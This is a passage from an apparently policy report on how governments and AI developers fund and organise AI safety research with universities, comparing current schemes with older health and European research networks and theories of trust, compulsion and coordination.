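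The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing down, and the forum took over management. The companies' own association now runs a fund meant partly to support independent evaluations of their products. Nothing suggests that the forum planned this or has misused its position. Academics who want to be seen as independent may still hesitate to apply, and the forum could reassure them by letting outsiders choose the grantees again.

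The money is also running out. The latest grants used about half of the original sum, and an earlier group of grantees had already received some. The forum plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles. It has not announced that developers' staff will work with the grantees or that grantees will get special access to models, although it could arrange either at least as easily as any other sponsor.

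### Joint projects, consortia and national programmes

AISI has smaller schemes that involve academics more closely in its own work. Its *Academic Engagement* describes joint projects in which an academic and AISI researchers agree on a topic and usually work on it for four to six months. Sergey Levine at Berkeley worked with AISI on reducing deception by models, and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon worked with it on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. AISI provides funding or computing power case by case, and both sides publish the results. Academics have more influence over the agenda than in a grant competition, and their work may be used in real model tests.

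Academics can also help choose the research questions. AISI held workshops on the security of AI systems at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, and turned the discussions into a "problem book" of open questions. It then drew on the book when listing its priorities for joint work.

AISI's *Grants* describes two further schemes, both more conventional. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, gives universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 for work on subjects such as cyber-attacks and misuse. An earlier scheme supports 20 projects on risks to society as a whole, such as failures of AI in banks or power grids.

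The United States brought in university researchers through a consortium, which the Commerce Department launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including universities, civil-society groups and the leading developers. Members signed a research agreement with NIST and joined working groups on generative AI risks, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming (adversarial testing), and safety and security. A professor could join the same working group as an OpenAI engineer, which a grant would not guarantee. But members did not receive grants, so professors had to find the time and computing elsewhere.

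NIST also kept control of the agenda. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Members could accept the new terms or leave. Some of the consortium's work seems to have continued after the changes at the institute, since a task group from a NIST-run consortium commented on the October 2026 practices for AI incidents. With so many members, most of the work depends on a few who volunteer, and the consortium has produced much more guidance than research.

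Canada splits its institute's work between CIFAR, which runs the research programme for academics, and a government laboratory, which carries out projects that ministries request. CIFAR already supported many of Canada's leading AI researchers through its university chairs, so the new institute did not have to build its own network. It also reserved up to $1 million for Canadians within the Alignment Project. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that four Canadian researchers won funding this way, including two Amii fellows, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang. A small country can use this approach to get its academics into a large foreign fund for relatively little money, if it accepts most of the fund's agenda.

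India built its AI safety institute out of universities. The government announced it in January 2025 with a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre coordinates projects at partner institutions on subjects such as machine unlearning and reducing bias. This design spares the government from hiring a large technical staff and suits work on Indian languages and conditions. It is less suited to testing unreleased models, because a developer that already worries about showing its model to one government office would have to trust several universities.

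| Route | Who sets the agenda | Who pays | Besides money | Developers' models and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | AISI, with advisers; researchers choose methods | Governments, companies, philanthropists | Cloud and API credits, mentoring | Commercial models through an API |
| AI Safety Fund | The fund, through calls for proposals | Four developers and philanthropists | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |
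| AISI joint projects | AISI and the academic together | AISI, case by case | Work with AISI's researchers | Nothing promised |
| US consortium | NIST | Members bear their own costs | Contact with other members | Staff in working groups; no models promised |
| Canada's programme | CIFAR and its partners | Canadian government | CIFAR's existing research network | Nothing promised |
| India's institute | The central hub | Indian government | A place in a national programme | Nothing promised |

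None of these routes legally requires anyone to join. For researchers, the grant funds and the Canadian and Indian programmes are on the second step of the scale of compulsion, because those who reject the priorities, reports and meetings get no money. The US consortium is on the third step, because NIST fixed the form and organisations chose whether to enter. AISI's joint projects are closest to the fourth step, though most have just two partners.

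Developers have fewer obligations under the same schemes. A grantee who misses a milestone may lose the next payment, but a company meets all its obligations by giving money, even if it gives no access to its models.

### The pledges of October 2026

In October 2026 companies promised British researchers much more computing power, including $50 million worth a year from Nvidia. On paper, one year of Nvidia's pledge is worth more than the whole Alignment Project (about $36 million). At an assumed $3 an hour per GPU, it would keep about 1,900 GPUs running all year. Academics typically have four, so this would be a big improvement for safety researchers if they get a good share of it.

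But computing can't pay a doctoral student, and its dollar value depends on the price Nvidia sets for it. It also doesn't give researchers access to closed models. A group with a thousand GPUs can train and examine its own models, or study those with public weights, but it still can't examine the internals of GPT-6 Astra.

The British government's AI Biosecurity Lab combines public money with company credits. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that the government has committed £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic will each provide £100 million in credits. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, describes the credits as "up to" 200 million, so the companies may end up giving less. (The article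 prints euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds.)

| Contribution | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | Up to £100 million | Credits for models and computing |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Credits for models |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | Gemini models and work by its biosecurity experts |
| Basecamp Research | No figure | Biology models and technical expertise |

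Calling this a £300 million laboratory would be misleading, because only the public third of that sum can pay for scientists, equipment and a building. The companies set the price of the credits themselves, and they charge more for a prompt than it costs them to serve. Some of the credits will go unused if the lab can't find enough useful work for the models.

The credits could still matter a great deal. Searching for signs of a new pathogen may take millions of model queries, which a university grant would not cover. A biosecurity lab also has to ask questions that public models often refuse to answer. Neither Engadget nor Reid mentions whether the lab will get versions with fewer safeguards, and for some of its research such access will matter more than the number of credits.

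Unusually, Google DeepMind's biosecurity experts will do research with the lab, whereas the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund don't promise their grantees such help from developers. The lab will be an independent non-profit that works with public bodies and academic institutions. If it brings academics into its projects instead of hiring them away from their universities, a university biologist might work with a developer's researchers for the first time.

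At the same time, the government announced another £120 million for AISI, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. AISI could use part of it for the academic grants it said it expected to offer, but according to Reid's report of the announcement, the government set no amount aside for them.

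## What became of research networks set up by governments?

The first AI safety institute dates only from 2023, and the first round of the Alignment Project will be hard to judge before 2028. There are older cases in health care and European science, where governments began paying for large research networks in the 2000s or earlier, and evaluators and auditors later examined the results. The members were universities, hospitals, companies and public laboratories. Like a university and a frontier AI developer, they needed things from each other but answered to different employers and had different ideas of a good result.

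Most of these governments used money rather than law to get organisations to join, so those that disliked the terms could stay out. There is therefore better evidence on how networks fare when a sponsor designs them than on how they fare when membership is compulsory.

### England's health research collaborations

Medical researchers often find out what works long before doctors and nurses change what they do. To shorten this delay, the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which funds research for England's National Health Service (NHS), set up regional partnerships between universities and local health services in 2008. These were called Collaborations for Leadership in Applied Health Research and Care (CLAHRCs). Each had to research practical questions of care, put findings into use, and make local health services better at using research.

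The NIHR chose nine partnerships from 22 bids in an open competition (Kislov, Harvey and Walshe, 2011, *Collaborations for Leadership in Applied Health Research and Care*). Each could receive up to £10 million over five years, and its NHS partners had to contribute at least as much. The programme therefore came to roughly £200 million, half of it from the NIHR.

Bidding was voluntary, and the partners wrote their own research agendas to suit their region's needs. A hospital that stayed out lost only the chance of a share in the money. But a university could not get the grant without NHS partners willing to pay, so the collaborations were on the second step of the scale of compulsion, where membership is a condition of funding. The matching rule also made the NHS partners more demanding. A senior clinician in one collaboration told evaluators that the health service had invested a good deal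 and wanted benefits for patients in return.

### Three collaborations up close

The NIHR paid for four independent evaluations, which cost between £465,000 and £600,000 each. One of them, *Collective action for implementation* (Rycroft-Malone, Burton and colleagues, 2016), followed three collaborations between 2009 and 2014. More than 200 people took part, but that figure includes people at meetings the evaluators observed and at a forum where the evaluators presented their findings. The core of the study is 114 interviews in four rounds. After each round the evaluators revised their explanation of what helped or hindered the work, and they used the last round to test it.

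The three sites have invented names. At Oakdown, the university and the health service already had working relationships when they wrote their bid. Hazeldean and Ashgrove had few such relationships and had to form them one activity at a time. A clinical academic at Ashgrove said that becoming known and accepted in local primary care had taken about 12 months, which is a fifth of a five-year grant.

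Earlier ties helped a collaboration to get going sooner. They don't fully explain which sites achieved something for patients, though:

| Site | Earlier ties between university and health service | Leadership | Direct effects on care within the funding period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakdown | In place at the time of the bid | Spread across the collaboration | Several |
| Hazeldean | Little to build on | Centralised | Several |
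| Ashgrove | Little to build on | Spread across the collaboration | Less evident |

Hazeldean had neither the ties nor the open style of leadership that the evaluators favoured. People there described "command and control" and said that their leaders kept staff in clearly defined boxes. Yet Hazeldean helped detect a disease earlier across its region. Like Oakdown, it ran limited projects to improve particular services, such as the care of people with chronic kidney disease. These projects gave doctors and researchers a definite job to do together, and produced most of the visible changes in care. Three sites are too few to separate the effect of ties from the effect of well-chosen projects, but Hazeldean shows that partners without a shared history can make some progress within five years.

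The collaborations' structure hindered their work at all three sites. They divided the work into themes and usually put research and implementation (getting findings into use) in different ones, so the two groups of staff had little reason to meet. One leader at Hazeldean described a room with the implementation team at one end and the researchers at the other.

Such a division can suit everyone for a while. *Learning from the emergence of NIHR Collaborations for Leadership in Applied Health* (Kislov, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reviews several studies, including one of the Greater Manchester collaboration. Researchers and implementation staff there had different incentives and different views of what counts as good evidence. Keeping the two groups apart prevented open conflict, but it also meant that they never had to settle their differences or develop a common way of working.

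Money and contracts made the division hard to undo. One leader at Ashgrove estimated that about 80% of the funds had gone to research and 20% to implementation, and would have changed the split in a new bid. By then it was late to change it, because the NIHR assessed each collaboration against the plan in its contract. The NIHR also asked for the same figures it collected from its other research programmes, such as papers published and grant income, and for case studies of the effects on patients. A leader at Hazeldean admitted to designing the collaboration around these measures, and doubted that doing so could give its partners what they needed.

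### People who could work on both sides

The collaborations' most visible investment in joint work was in boundary spanners, people whose job is to work across two organisations and who are credible in both. Oakdown had a facilitator who knew the local hospital well. After hospital staff came to study days, she worked with them on the wards and kept repeating the message. Rycroft-Malone and colleagues consider such people essential, and think contact between partners and effects on care would both have been limited without them.

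The most successful boundary spanners got the two sides to make something together. In one project, they made a form for assessing a patient's risk of dangerous blood clots. A national body had already issued guidance on the subject, but the people who would use the form helped adapt it to local conditions. Staff were more likely to use a tool if they had helped make it.

The job was hard to sustain, however. Several of the studies in Kislov and colleagues' review found that employers gave boundary spanners little support or recognition, and that the work led to no obvious next post. In Greater Manchester, the facilitators gained authority, gradually became managers and spent less time bringing people together. When doctors took on the role, their professional authority could get in the way of helping others reach their own solution. A hospital or university that lends someone for two years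 should therefore settle what that person will do afterwards.

Boundary spanners also had to give each side its own reason to take part. Oakdown chose some projects because they matched targets that the hospitals had to meet or lose part of their income. Academics needed papers that would count in the national assessment of university research, and one at Ashgrove doubted that the collaboration had produced enough of them. Several leaders felt like salespeople, and the health service responded best when they could say which of its existing problems a project would solve.

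The NIHR damaged cooperation among its nine collaborations when it invited bids for a second round, which made them rivals for the money. Oakdown's leaders decided to tell the others little about what they had learned or planned to do next. Oakdown had the best local connections of the three sites, and its leaders had probably learned a good deal that would have been useful elsewhere. A sponsor that wants its networks to learn from each other could ask them to publish their lessons before it opens the next competition.

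These findings come from sites that had agreed to help design the study. Managers at each site supplied names of people to interview, and members of the collaborations sat on the research team. That could have made the results too favourable, so the criticism, of which the evaluators reported a good deal, is more believable. A more serious weakness is that the study describes how three collaborations developed without comparing them to anything, so it cannot show how much care would have improved in the same regions without them.

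### Twenty-six evaluations and little on patients

Kislov and colleagues searched for all evaluations of the programme published up to June 2018 and found 26, reported in 37 papers. Four were the large evaluations that the NIHR commissioned for about £2.2 million in total. The other 22 each covered aspects of a single collaboration, mostly through interviews and observation. Kislov and colleagues worked at the Greater Manchester collaboration, so they had no obvious reason to play down the programme's results.

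Kislov and colleagues found plenty of material on leadership, structure and the gap between researchers and practitioners. They found very little on whether patients received better care, and no sign that anyone had assessed this systematically or planned to. This is partly understandable, because changes in care take years to show and it is difficult to separate the effect of a collaboration from everything else that happens in a health service. But they also suspect that the evaluators cared more about producing academic papers than about telling practitioners what works, which was a fault of the researchers they were studying too.

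Earlier research provided little evidence that cooperation between researchers and health services leads to greater use of research. Rycroft-Malone and colleagues searched publications from 1994 to 2014 for such evidence and found ten relevant papers, hardly any of which directly linked cooperation to greater use.

The evaluations did find smaller gains. One study surveyed the personal networks of key people in 2011 and 2013 and concluded that the programme had created more relationships between research and practice. Another found some evidence that academics had become more interested in the questions health services wanted answered, and that the officials who buy care had begun to see the collaborations as a source of support. The collaborations thought five years was too short to change how the health service worked. In the collaboration for Leicester, Northamptonshire and Rutland, members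 pursued different goals until an outside advisory review prompted them to act together.

In 2014 the NIHR funded a second round of 13 collaborations, before any of the four commissioned evaluations had published its final report, though the evaluators may have passed on early findings informally. In October 2019 it replaced the programme with 15 Applied Research Collaborations, which again join universities to health and care organisations in their regions. The model has lasted much longer than the pilots' five years. This suggests that the funder and the partners wanted to continue, but it is only weak evidence that patients benefited, because the NIHR first extended the programme without a proper measure of its effects.

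### Europe's Networks of Excellence

The European Union set its networks a more ambitious goal. In each Network of Excellence, institutions from several countries were to combine their research so thoroughly that they would stay combined after the grant ended. Officials called this "durable integration". The networks were part of the Sixth Framework Programme, the EU's common research budget of about €17 billion for 2002 to 2006. The European Commission, which ran the programme, believed that European research suffered from scattered investment and fragmented policies.

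The EU paid €1.2 billion for 167 of these networks, with about 5,000 participants, according to the European Court of Auditors' 2009 audit, *‘Networks of Excellence’ and ‘Integrated Projects’ in Community research policy*. The average network had about 30 partners and received €7 million.

Thirty organisations make 435 pairs, and each organisation received little money. The High-level Expert Panel's *Evaluation of the effectiveness of the New Instruments of Framework Programme VI* (2004) estimated from the first competitions that a partner in a network received about €45,000 a year. That might pay for one junior researcher, but it gives a university or company little incentive to reorganise its research around the work of 29 others.

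No law required anyone to join, and applicants chose their own partners. The networks therefore belong on the same step as the English collaborations, but Brussels pushed applicants harder towards large consortia. Networks and large joint projects took 77% of the money in the first competitions, so research groups that preferred smaller consortia had to compete for much of the remaining 23%. Many applicants also believed that only large bids would succeed. In the panel's survey, 61% said that partnerships were being enlarged artificially. Applicants at the panel's hearings gave examples of the cost of preparing a bid, all well above €100,000.

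### An early warning about the goal

The panel had nine members under Ramon Marimon, an economist and former Spanish state secretary for research. It had 275 usable survey replies from coordinators of successful and unsuccessful bids, and it held hearings in Rome, Prague and Munich. When its report appeared in June 2004, the networks were too new for anyone to know how they would end. The panel could judge their design, though, and it thought the main problem was the concept of durable integration itself.

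The panel supported bringing European researchers together and wanted the EU to keep the networks. But many organisations, especially companies, did not want to commit for as long as the designers had intended. Small firms found it almost impossible to get into a network. The panel recommended that networks come in different sizes and allow different forms of cooperation. A group that only wanted to share data and train students together could then have said so, instead of promising to merge its research.

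The Commission accepted many of the panel's points and had already begun to correct some weaknesses. CORDIS's *FP6 midterm evaluation report having important impact on research policy discussions* reports that the Commission and the panel still disagreed on whether a network should have to aim for durable integration. Five years later, the auditors measured the networks against that aim.

### What the auditors found

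The auditors visited 36 coordinators and participants in 14 projects, eight of which were Networks of Excellence. They held discussions with 60 researchers, surveyed 387 organisations, and analysed reports by independent experts on 399 projects, including 101 networks. This evidence is much broader than that from the English case studies, but it includes less about how people in any one network got along.

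The networks did well at ordinary cooperation. All the projects the auditors visited had brought together organisations from different countries and disciplines. In the survey, every network coordinator and 92% of the other participants were satisfied with how their network promoted high-quality joint research. Grant recipients are likely to give favourable answers, but the independent experts also judged cooperation effective in a large majority of projects. Networks exchanged doctoral students and staff, ran summer schools and joint workshops, and paid for joint research projects.

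The auditors then checked four things that lasting integration would need:

| What they checked | What they found in the audited networks |
|---|---|
| Did members commit a significant share of their research? | Most committed a relatively small part |
| Did the network control the resources that members promised? | Members did not let its governing bodies decide how to use them |
| Did the leading scientists named in the plans take part? | In most cases the key ones did not |
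| Would the joint work continue after EU funding? | No audited network had made it self-sustaining |

The second row is especially informative. A network's board could organise a conference or award a small internal grant without taking anything from its members, but it could not tell a university which laboratory to expand or close. Members had agreed to integrate but kept control of the decisions that integration required.

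One information technology network had typically mixed results. Its many universities and companies created new knowledge with possible commercial uses and built a website that collected research in their field. Several of them also founded a school. When the grant ended, they applied for and received a second. The participants the auditors visited said they could not keep up the joint activities without EU money.

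The auditors visited only eight of the 167 networks. The Commission replied that several others had reached self-sustaining integration, more often in information technology and nanotechnology. It also thought the audit had come too early for a final verdict. Its strongest evidence came from the independent experts, who found full integration in 59 of the 101 networks they reviewed.

However, the experts reviewed the networks while the EU was still funding them. Partners may integrate their work thoroughly during a grant and stop working together when it ends. In 2008 another expert group, working for the Commission, concluded that only a minority of the networks had made convincing progress towards surviving without EU money. The audit's general finding therefore looks sound, even if a few networks did better than the eight in the sample.

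### Why the partners did not merge their work

The auditors gave two main explanations. The first was that many members had previously competed with each other and were reluctant to make long-term commitments. Public research centres could not easily combine their work because each had its own institutional structure and budget, while companies worried about who would own the results. The second was that even the maximum of five years proved too short, and in five of the eight networks the auditors visited, the planned duration was cut during negotiations with the Commission.

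There were also faults in how the Commission ran the programme. Contracts took about 13 months to conclude, compared with nine under the previous programme, so some partners began work before they had a legal right to the money. In 11 of the 14 projects that the auditors examined, the Commission had asked for changes during negotiations without explicitly linking them to the programme's aims. These changes could affect a project's length or its membership, even when the partners had chosen each other.

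Many members also only partly understood what they had joined. The auditors asked whether people had properly understood the difference between the two new types of project when they applied. Among network coordinators, 86% said they definitely had, compared with 53% of other participants. Many saw the networks mainly as a way to meet colleagues. In a network of 30 partners, the coordinator may well have been the only person who had read all the rules, and a partner who expected conferences would naturally resist giving up control of a budget.

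The audit shows that members kept control over their own resources even after several years of satisfactory cooperation. Former rivals who refuse to pool their money may distrust each other, but a public university may also lack the legal power to hand its budget to a consortium, even if it trusts its partners. The auditors did not measure trust, so it is unclear which explanation applies.

The EU may also have set the wrong test, which was whether independent institutions would permanently join parts of their research in return for a modest sum. Many networks failed that test but succeeded in training doctoral students and sharing results across borders, which are worth paying for even if they stop when the grant does. The EU continued to fund networks under its next research programme, which began in 2007, but on a smaller scale. The average number of partners fell to slightly under 20.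 The networks and large joint projects together had taken almost half of the previous budget, and up to February 2009 they received 16% of the new one.

A network for AI safety could easily repeat this mistake. A sponsor might reasonably ask a developer and several universities to agree on test methods, exchange staff and publish results together. But if it also asked them to place models and computing power under a joint board, it would be asking for control that Europe's universities and companies refused to give up even over much less valuable property.

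### Collaboration under orders

The English and European programmes attracted members with grants. *Governance, Power, and Mandated Collaboration in an Interorganizational Network* (Rodríguez, Langley, Béland and Denis, 2007) examined three collaborations between public health-care organisations that an authority required to work together. That requirement is much closer to a legal duty to join than anything in the English or European programmes, and the collaborations had poor results.

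The study suggests that ordering organisations to collaborate is not enough to make them cooperate. It is weaker evidence that the order itself caused the problems. All three collaborations were mandatory, so the study cannot show whether the same organisations would have done better, or worked together at all, if the authority had left the choice to them.

Public health-care organisations also get most of their money and much of their authority from government. If a government struggles to make even these organisations cooperate, it should expect at least as much difficulty with a private developer that does not need its grants. But these organisations had to run joint services, which takes daily effort and goodwill from many people. A duty to hand over a model for testing on a set date would require much less and be easier to check.

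### Australia's research centres

Australia's federal government started its Cooperative Research Centres in 1990. Each centre brings universities, companies and public laboratories together for several years to work on a problem the partners have proposed. They apply jointly for a competitive grant and add their own cash, staff or equipment. As in England and the EU, applying is voluntary, but partners must join to receive the money. The Australian partners have more say over the centre's purpose, and a company can join to develop a product it hopes to sell.

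Some centres created such products. A centre for eye research, whose partners included the national science agency CSIRO and the company CIBA Vision, helped to develop contact lenses that people can wear day and night for up to a month. The work needed materials science, clinical studies and a manufacturer, and no university department could have supplied all three.

Partners from different sectors also competed, even while they shared a centre. A company may want to keep a result secret until it has a patent, while a doctoral student needs to publish the same result to graduate. A university and a public laboratory may collaborate on one project and compete for the next grant. A researcher on loan to a centre still depends on the home employer for promotion, and may get little credit there for work done under the centre's name. A joint contract can settle who owns a patent and how long a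 paper must wait, but it cannot remove the partners' conflicting interests.

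## Is compulsion the problem, or missing trust?

The older networks were fairly good at getting people to meet, train students and publish together, but did much worse when members had to give something up. There are three plausible explanations. Sponsors may have pushed organisations into arrangements they would not have chosen. Members may have lacked trust, which means being willing to depend on a partner who could harm you, because you expect that partner to be competent and keep its promises. Or the networks may have had too many members to coordinate, however willing and trusting they were.

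A sponsor needs to know which explanation is right because the remedies differ. If compulsion is the problem, the sponsor should let organisations choose their partners and accept that some will stay away. If distrust is the problem, it should give members time to get to know each other before asking them for anything valuable. If the problem is the effort of coordinating so many members, it should start with fewer or pay someone to coordinate them, because even two years of building trust among sixty organisations would not reduce the number to coordinate.

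| Explanation | When networks should do badly | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | An authority requires membership, even if members trust each other | Mandated networks that do as well as similar voluntary ones |
| Lack of trust | Members distrust each other, even if they joined freely | Distrustful members who cooperate well |
| Coordination cost | There are many members, even if all are willing | Large networks that do as well as small ones without extra coordination |

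### Forcing organisations to join

Sullivan, Yeo and Kim (2024), in *Am I My Brothers' Keeper?*, reviewed the research on mandated collaboration, which they define as collaboration that a third party requires and enforces. They found that authorities use it for complex problems in several policy areas and enforce it through either orders or market-based incentives. The definition therefore covers both a legal duty to join and a grant that only members can get. They also found that the success of a mandated collaboration depends on its context, which suggests that compulsion does not always ruin cooperation.

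According to the review, researchers also do not know how mandated collaboration achieves policy goals, whether the authority that requires it is itself one of the collaborators, or how willing the other participants are. The last gap is the most serious here, because compulsion is supposed to do harm by bringing in members who do not want to be there. A study that does not measure willingness will group a hospital that was ordered into a network it already meant to join with hospitals that joined reluctantly.

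Ansell and Gash (2008), in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, studied a related subject, formal forums in which a public agency tries to reach decisions by consensus with companies, campaign groups or citizens. They collected 137 cases, such as partnerships that manage a river basin. They first tried to analyse the cases statistically, but the original studies used different terms and left out much of the necessary information. They then built a model from one group of cases and checked it against three more groups in turn, revising it as they went.

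This method is good at finding conditions that often matter, but it cannot measure how much each one matters. American cases and disputes over natural resources are overrepresented. Farmers and environmentalists who share a river have to deal with each other for decades, whereas a developer and a university can stop working together after one project.

Ansell and Gash conclude that mandates may be critical when organisations have little incentive to take part. But they warn that a mandate can hide a lack of commitment, because members may turn up only to meet a legal obligation. Whoever runs the network still has to persuade members that taking part is worth their effort.

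The case for mandates is that they would bring in organisations that would otherwise stay away, which may be the ones a network needs most. A developer that reports how its safeguards failed gives competitors useful information and gets nothing in return unless they report their own failures, so each developer could reasonably wait for the others to go first. A rule that binds all of them removes this disadvantage, so a company might welcome a duty it would not have taken on alone.

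A government can also make cooperation more attractive without requiring it. In a Nevada dispute that Ansell and Gash describe, a court refused to overturn the emergency listing of a tortoise as an endangered species. The parties could no longer hope to win in court, and they then collaborated successfully. The threat of new regulation can have the same effect. Some of the cooperation that researchers classify as voluntary has therefore happened under considerable pressure, which makes it harder to compare with mandated cooperation.

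The word "mandated" can mislead in the other direction too. Ansell and Gash note that participation is typically voluntary even when a court or legislature has required the forum to exist. For example, a 1998 US law required states and localities that received federal job-training money to set up boards with public and private members, but a private company could presumably decline a seat. Evidence about mandated forums therefore doesn't tell us much about what happens when a law obliges private companies to take part. The three compulsory health-care collaborations described earlier come closer, but all their members were public organisations.

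### How trust is spread across a network

Provan and Kenis's theory can explain why some mandated networks fail and others do not. In it, trust can be spread widely or narrowly across a network. Six organisations make 15 pairs. If 13 of those pairs trust each other, the members can probably run the network together, even if the trust is not very deep. If only five pairs do, and the same hospital belongs to all five, the members could not run the network together. The hospital could still lead it, because each of the others has to trust only the hospital.

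Members also need some trust in each other to supervise a separate coordinating body. A sponsor might set up a neutral office because the members distrust each other, then find that the members cannot agree on what the office should do.

Provan and Kenis also distinguish trust, which comes from reputation and past dealings, from agreement on goals. A university and a developer may both want safer models, yet the university may not trust the developer to let it publish an embarrassing result. Similar goals can even hinder cooperation if they make the members competitors.

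The right form also depends on the work. Some networks need skills their members lack, such as writing joint grant applications, checking quality or settling disputes. A lead organisation or coordinating body can hire people with these skills. If the members run the network together, each has to find the skills among its own staff, who already have other jobs.

According to this theory, a network does worse the less its form suits its size, goals, tasks and the trust among its members. Members who set up their own network can change its form as it grows, but members of a mandated network may be stuck with the form the sponsor chose. Much of the harm from compulsion would then come from keeping a network in a form that doesn't suit it, and a sponsor could avoid some of that harm by choosing a suitable form or letting members change it.

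The EU's Networks of Excellence, which were large and included many former competitors, look like a bad fit, though it is easy to find a bad fit once a network has disappointed its sponsor. A fair test would classify each network when it started and predict its result before anyone knew it.

There is some direct evidence that trust matters. *Trust in Governance Networks* (Klijn, Edelenbos and Steijn, 2010) surveyed people involved in Dutch environmental projects online in 2006 and 2007, and found that respondents tended to rate a project's outcomes more highly when there was more trust in the project.

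They then added the project managers' strategies to the analysis, and the direct effect of trust on outcomes became smaller. The strategies also had a strong effect on trust. A good manager may therefore improve a project both by helping people trust each other and by running the work well. Researchers who leave management out of the analysis would attribute both improvements to trust.

The survey appears to have had 323 respondents, 111 of whom managed the projects, so about a third would have been judging the results of their own work. Their answers still have some value, since managers know a good deal about their projects, but managers also have a reason to remember both good relations and good results.

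Klijn and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Trust on Network Performance*, surveyed people in spatial planning networks in Taiwan, Spain and the Netherlands, and again concluded that trust matters for performance. The wider range of countries makes it less likely that the Dutch result depended on Dutch habits of consultation. They also described empirical studies of trust as still very scarce, even though many writers on networks treat trust as essential.

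But organisations can sometimes cooperate without trusting each other. Ansell and Gash found that bitter opponents could work together if they depended heavily on each other. In one case, a "balance of terror" kept rivals involved because each feared losing out if it left. In England, Hazeldean improved care even though its partners had few earlier ties. Parties that trust each other and share values may still fail to collaborate because each can reach its goals more easily alone. A survey of environmental groups in the San Francisco Bay Area found that close-knit cliques were less likely to favour collaborative strategies.

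Trust is therefore not enough for a network to function, and members can sometimes begin without it. In *Understanding inclusion in collaborative governance*, Ansell, Doberstein and colleagues propose that whether parties take part depends on incentives and mutual dependence as well as trust, and that someone also has to actively bring them in.

Mutual dependence may be the harder condition to meet in AI safety. Academic researchers and institutes need models that only developers have, while a developer can test its models itself, hire a private tester or turn to another government. Ansell and Gash found that trust is difficult to build when parties don't need each other much, because they keep looking at alternatives. A developer that needs something from a network may therefore be a more reliable member than one that needs nothing, even if it is more suspicious of the other members.

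### The price of coordination

A network of n organisations contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each organisation can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Ten organisations make 45 pairs and sixty make 1,770, so six times as many members means about 39 times as many relationships to maintain.

Suppose each pair talks for one hour a month. Each member would spend nine hours a month on these conversations in the ten-partner network, and 59 hours, more than a third of a full-time job, in the sixty-partner network.

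A network of 60 members can have a coordinating body deal with each one separately, which leaves only 60 links to maintain rather than one between every pair. In the Alignment Project, AISI similarly deals with each of the 60 projects and does not require them to work with each other. This reduces coordination work, but researchers on different projects may never learn that they are stuck on the same problem.

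Central coordination has other drawbacks. Provan and Kenis expect members to become less committed as they lose their say in decisions. Members may also feel left out when only the network's staff talk to funders. Running the network together avoids these problems, but members who start out enthusiastic can burn out. A few members then do most of the work and resent it, and the network drifts towards central control anyway.

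The best evidence on coordination comes from university science. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 research collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. They looked at how researchers coordinated and what the projects achieved, such as new knowledge, tools and trained students. Projects did better when researchers coordinated more, especially when they divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge to each other.

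Projects with more universities did less of this coordination and achieved less. Cummings and Kiesler used a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one thing affects another through a third, and found that insufficient coordination explained these projects' poorer results.

The projects that most needed coordination did the least of it, and distance is a likely reason. Two people in the same building can settle a misunderstanding in the corridor, but people at five universities have to arrange a call, and often none of them has the job of arranging it.

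Compulsion is a poor explanation for the weaker results in this study, because scientists normally choose their own partners when they apply for a research grant. Distrust might explain them, since people who hardly know each other may share less. Projects with many universities may also attempt harder problems. But if the cause is poor coordination, a network with many members could do well if its sponsors gave someone the time and money to coordinate it.

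Coordination can also fail when partners are willing and honest but misunderstand each other's roles. In one sea urchin fishery that Ansell and Gash mention, the divers thought they were assisting the fishery staff, while the staff expected the divers to lead some of the decisions. An institute and a university could easily have the same misunderstanding about who will write up a failed test, and a written division of tasks would be an easy way to prevent it.

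### What unequal power does to a mandate

Requiring everyone to attend does not give them equal influence. Ontario tried to make policy on job training and workplace safety through joint forums, but companies' privileged informal access to senior officials thwarted the attempt, according to a study that Ansell and Gash cite. Ansell and Gash also found that weaker parties often lack the time or technical knowledge to take part properly. In a network for AI safety, a developer could send a team of engineers and a lawyer to each meeting, while a university might send one professor who also has to teach.

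A coordinator can try to correct this, for example by paying for the weaker members' time or giving them expert help. But the stronger members may then stop seeing the coordinator as neutral. A safety institute that ran a network of developers and academics would have this problem. The more it helped academics ask for model access, the more developers might think it represented the academics.

Power also affects which kind of coordinating body a mandated network gets. In *The power dynamics of mandated network administrative organizations*, Saz-Carranza, Salvador Iborra and Albareda traced how these bodies developed in two networks that policy-makers had required. They concluded that the bodies differed because of who depended on whom. They propose that when members depend more on each other and on outsiders, the coordinating body will have more staff and wider responsibilities, and members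 will accept sharing control of its executive with the authority that created the network.

Two networks are weak evidence for a general rule, but the idea complicates Provan and Kenis's advice. A sponsor may work out which form would suit a network and still not get it, because the members bargain over the design. Developers that need little from the other members would probably prefer a small office that arranges meetings to a strong one that can ask for models and records. A law could create the stronger office, but that office would still need the developers' engineers to explain the records.

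Unequal power can also be useful. Hafer, Ran and Hossain (2022), in *Rethinking Perspectives of Power in Collaborative Governance*, classified 51 articles by how they treated power. They classed 24 as treating it mainly as a resource that some parties hold over others, and 17 mainly as an imbalance to correct. Only ten focused on how power changes as people work together or how it depends on the setting. Hafer and colleagues acknowledge that their classification was partly subjective.

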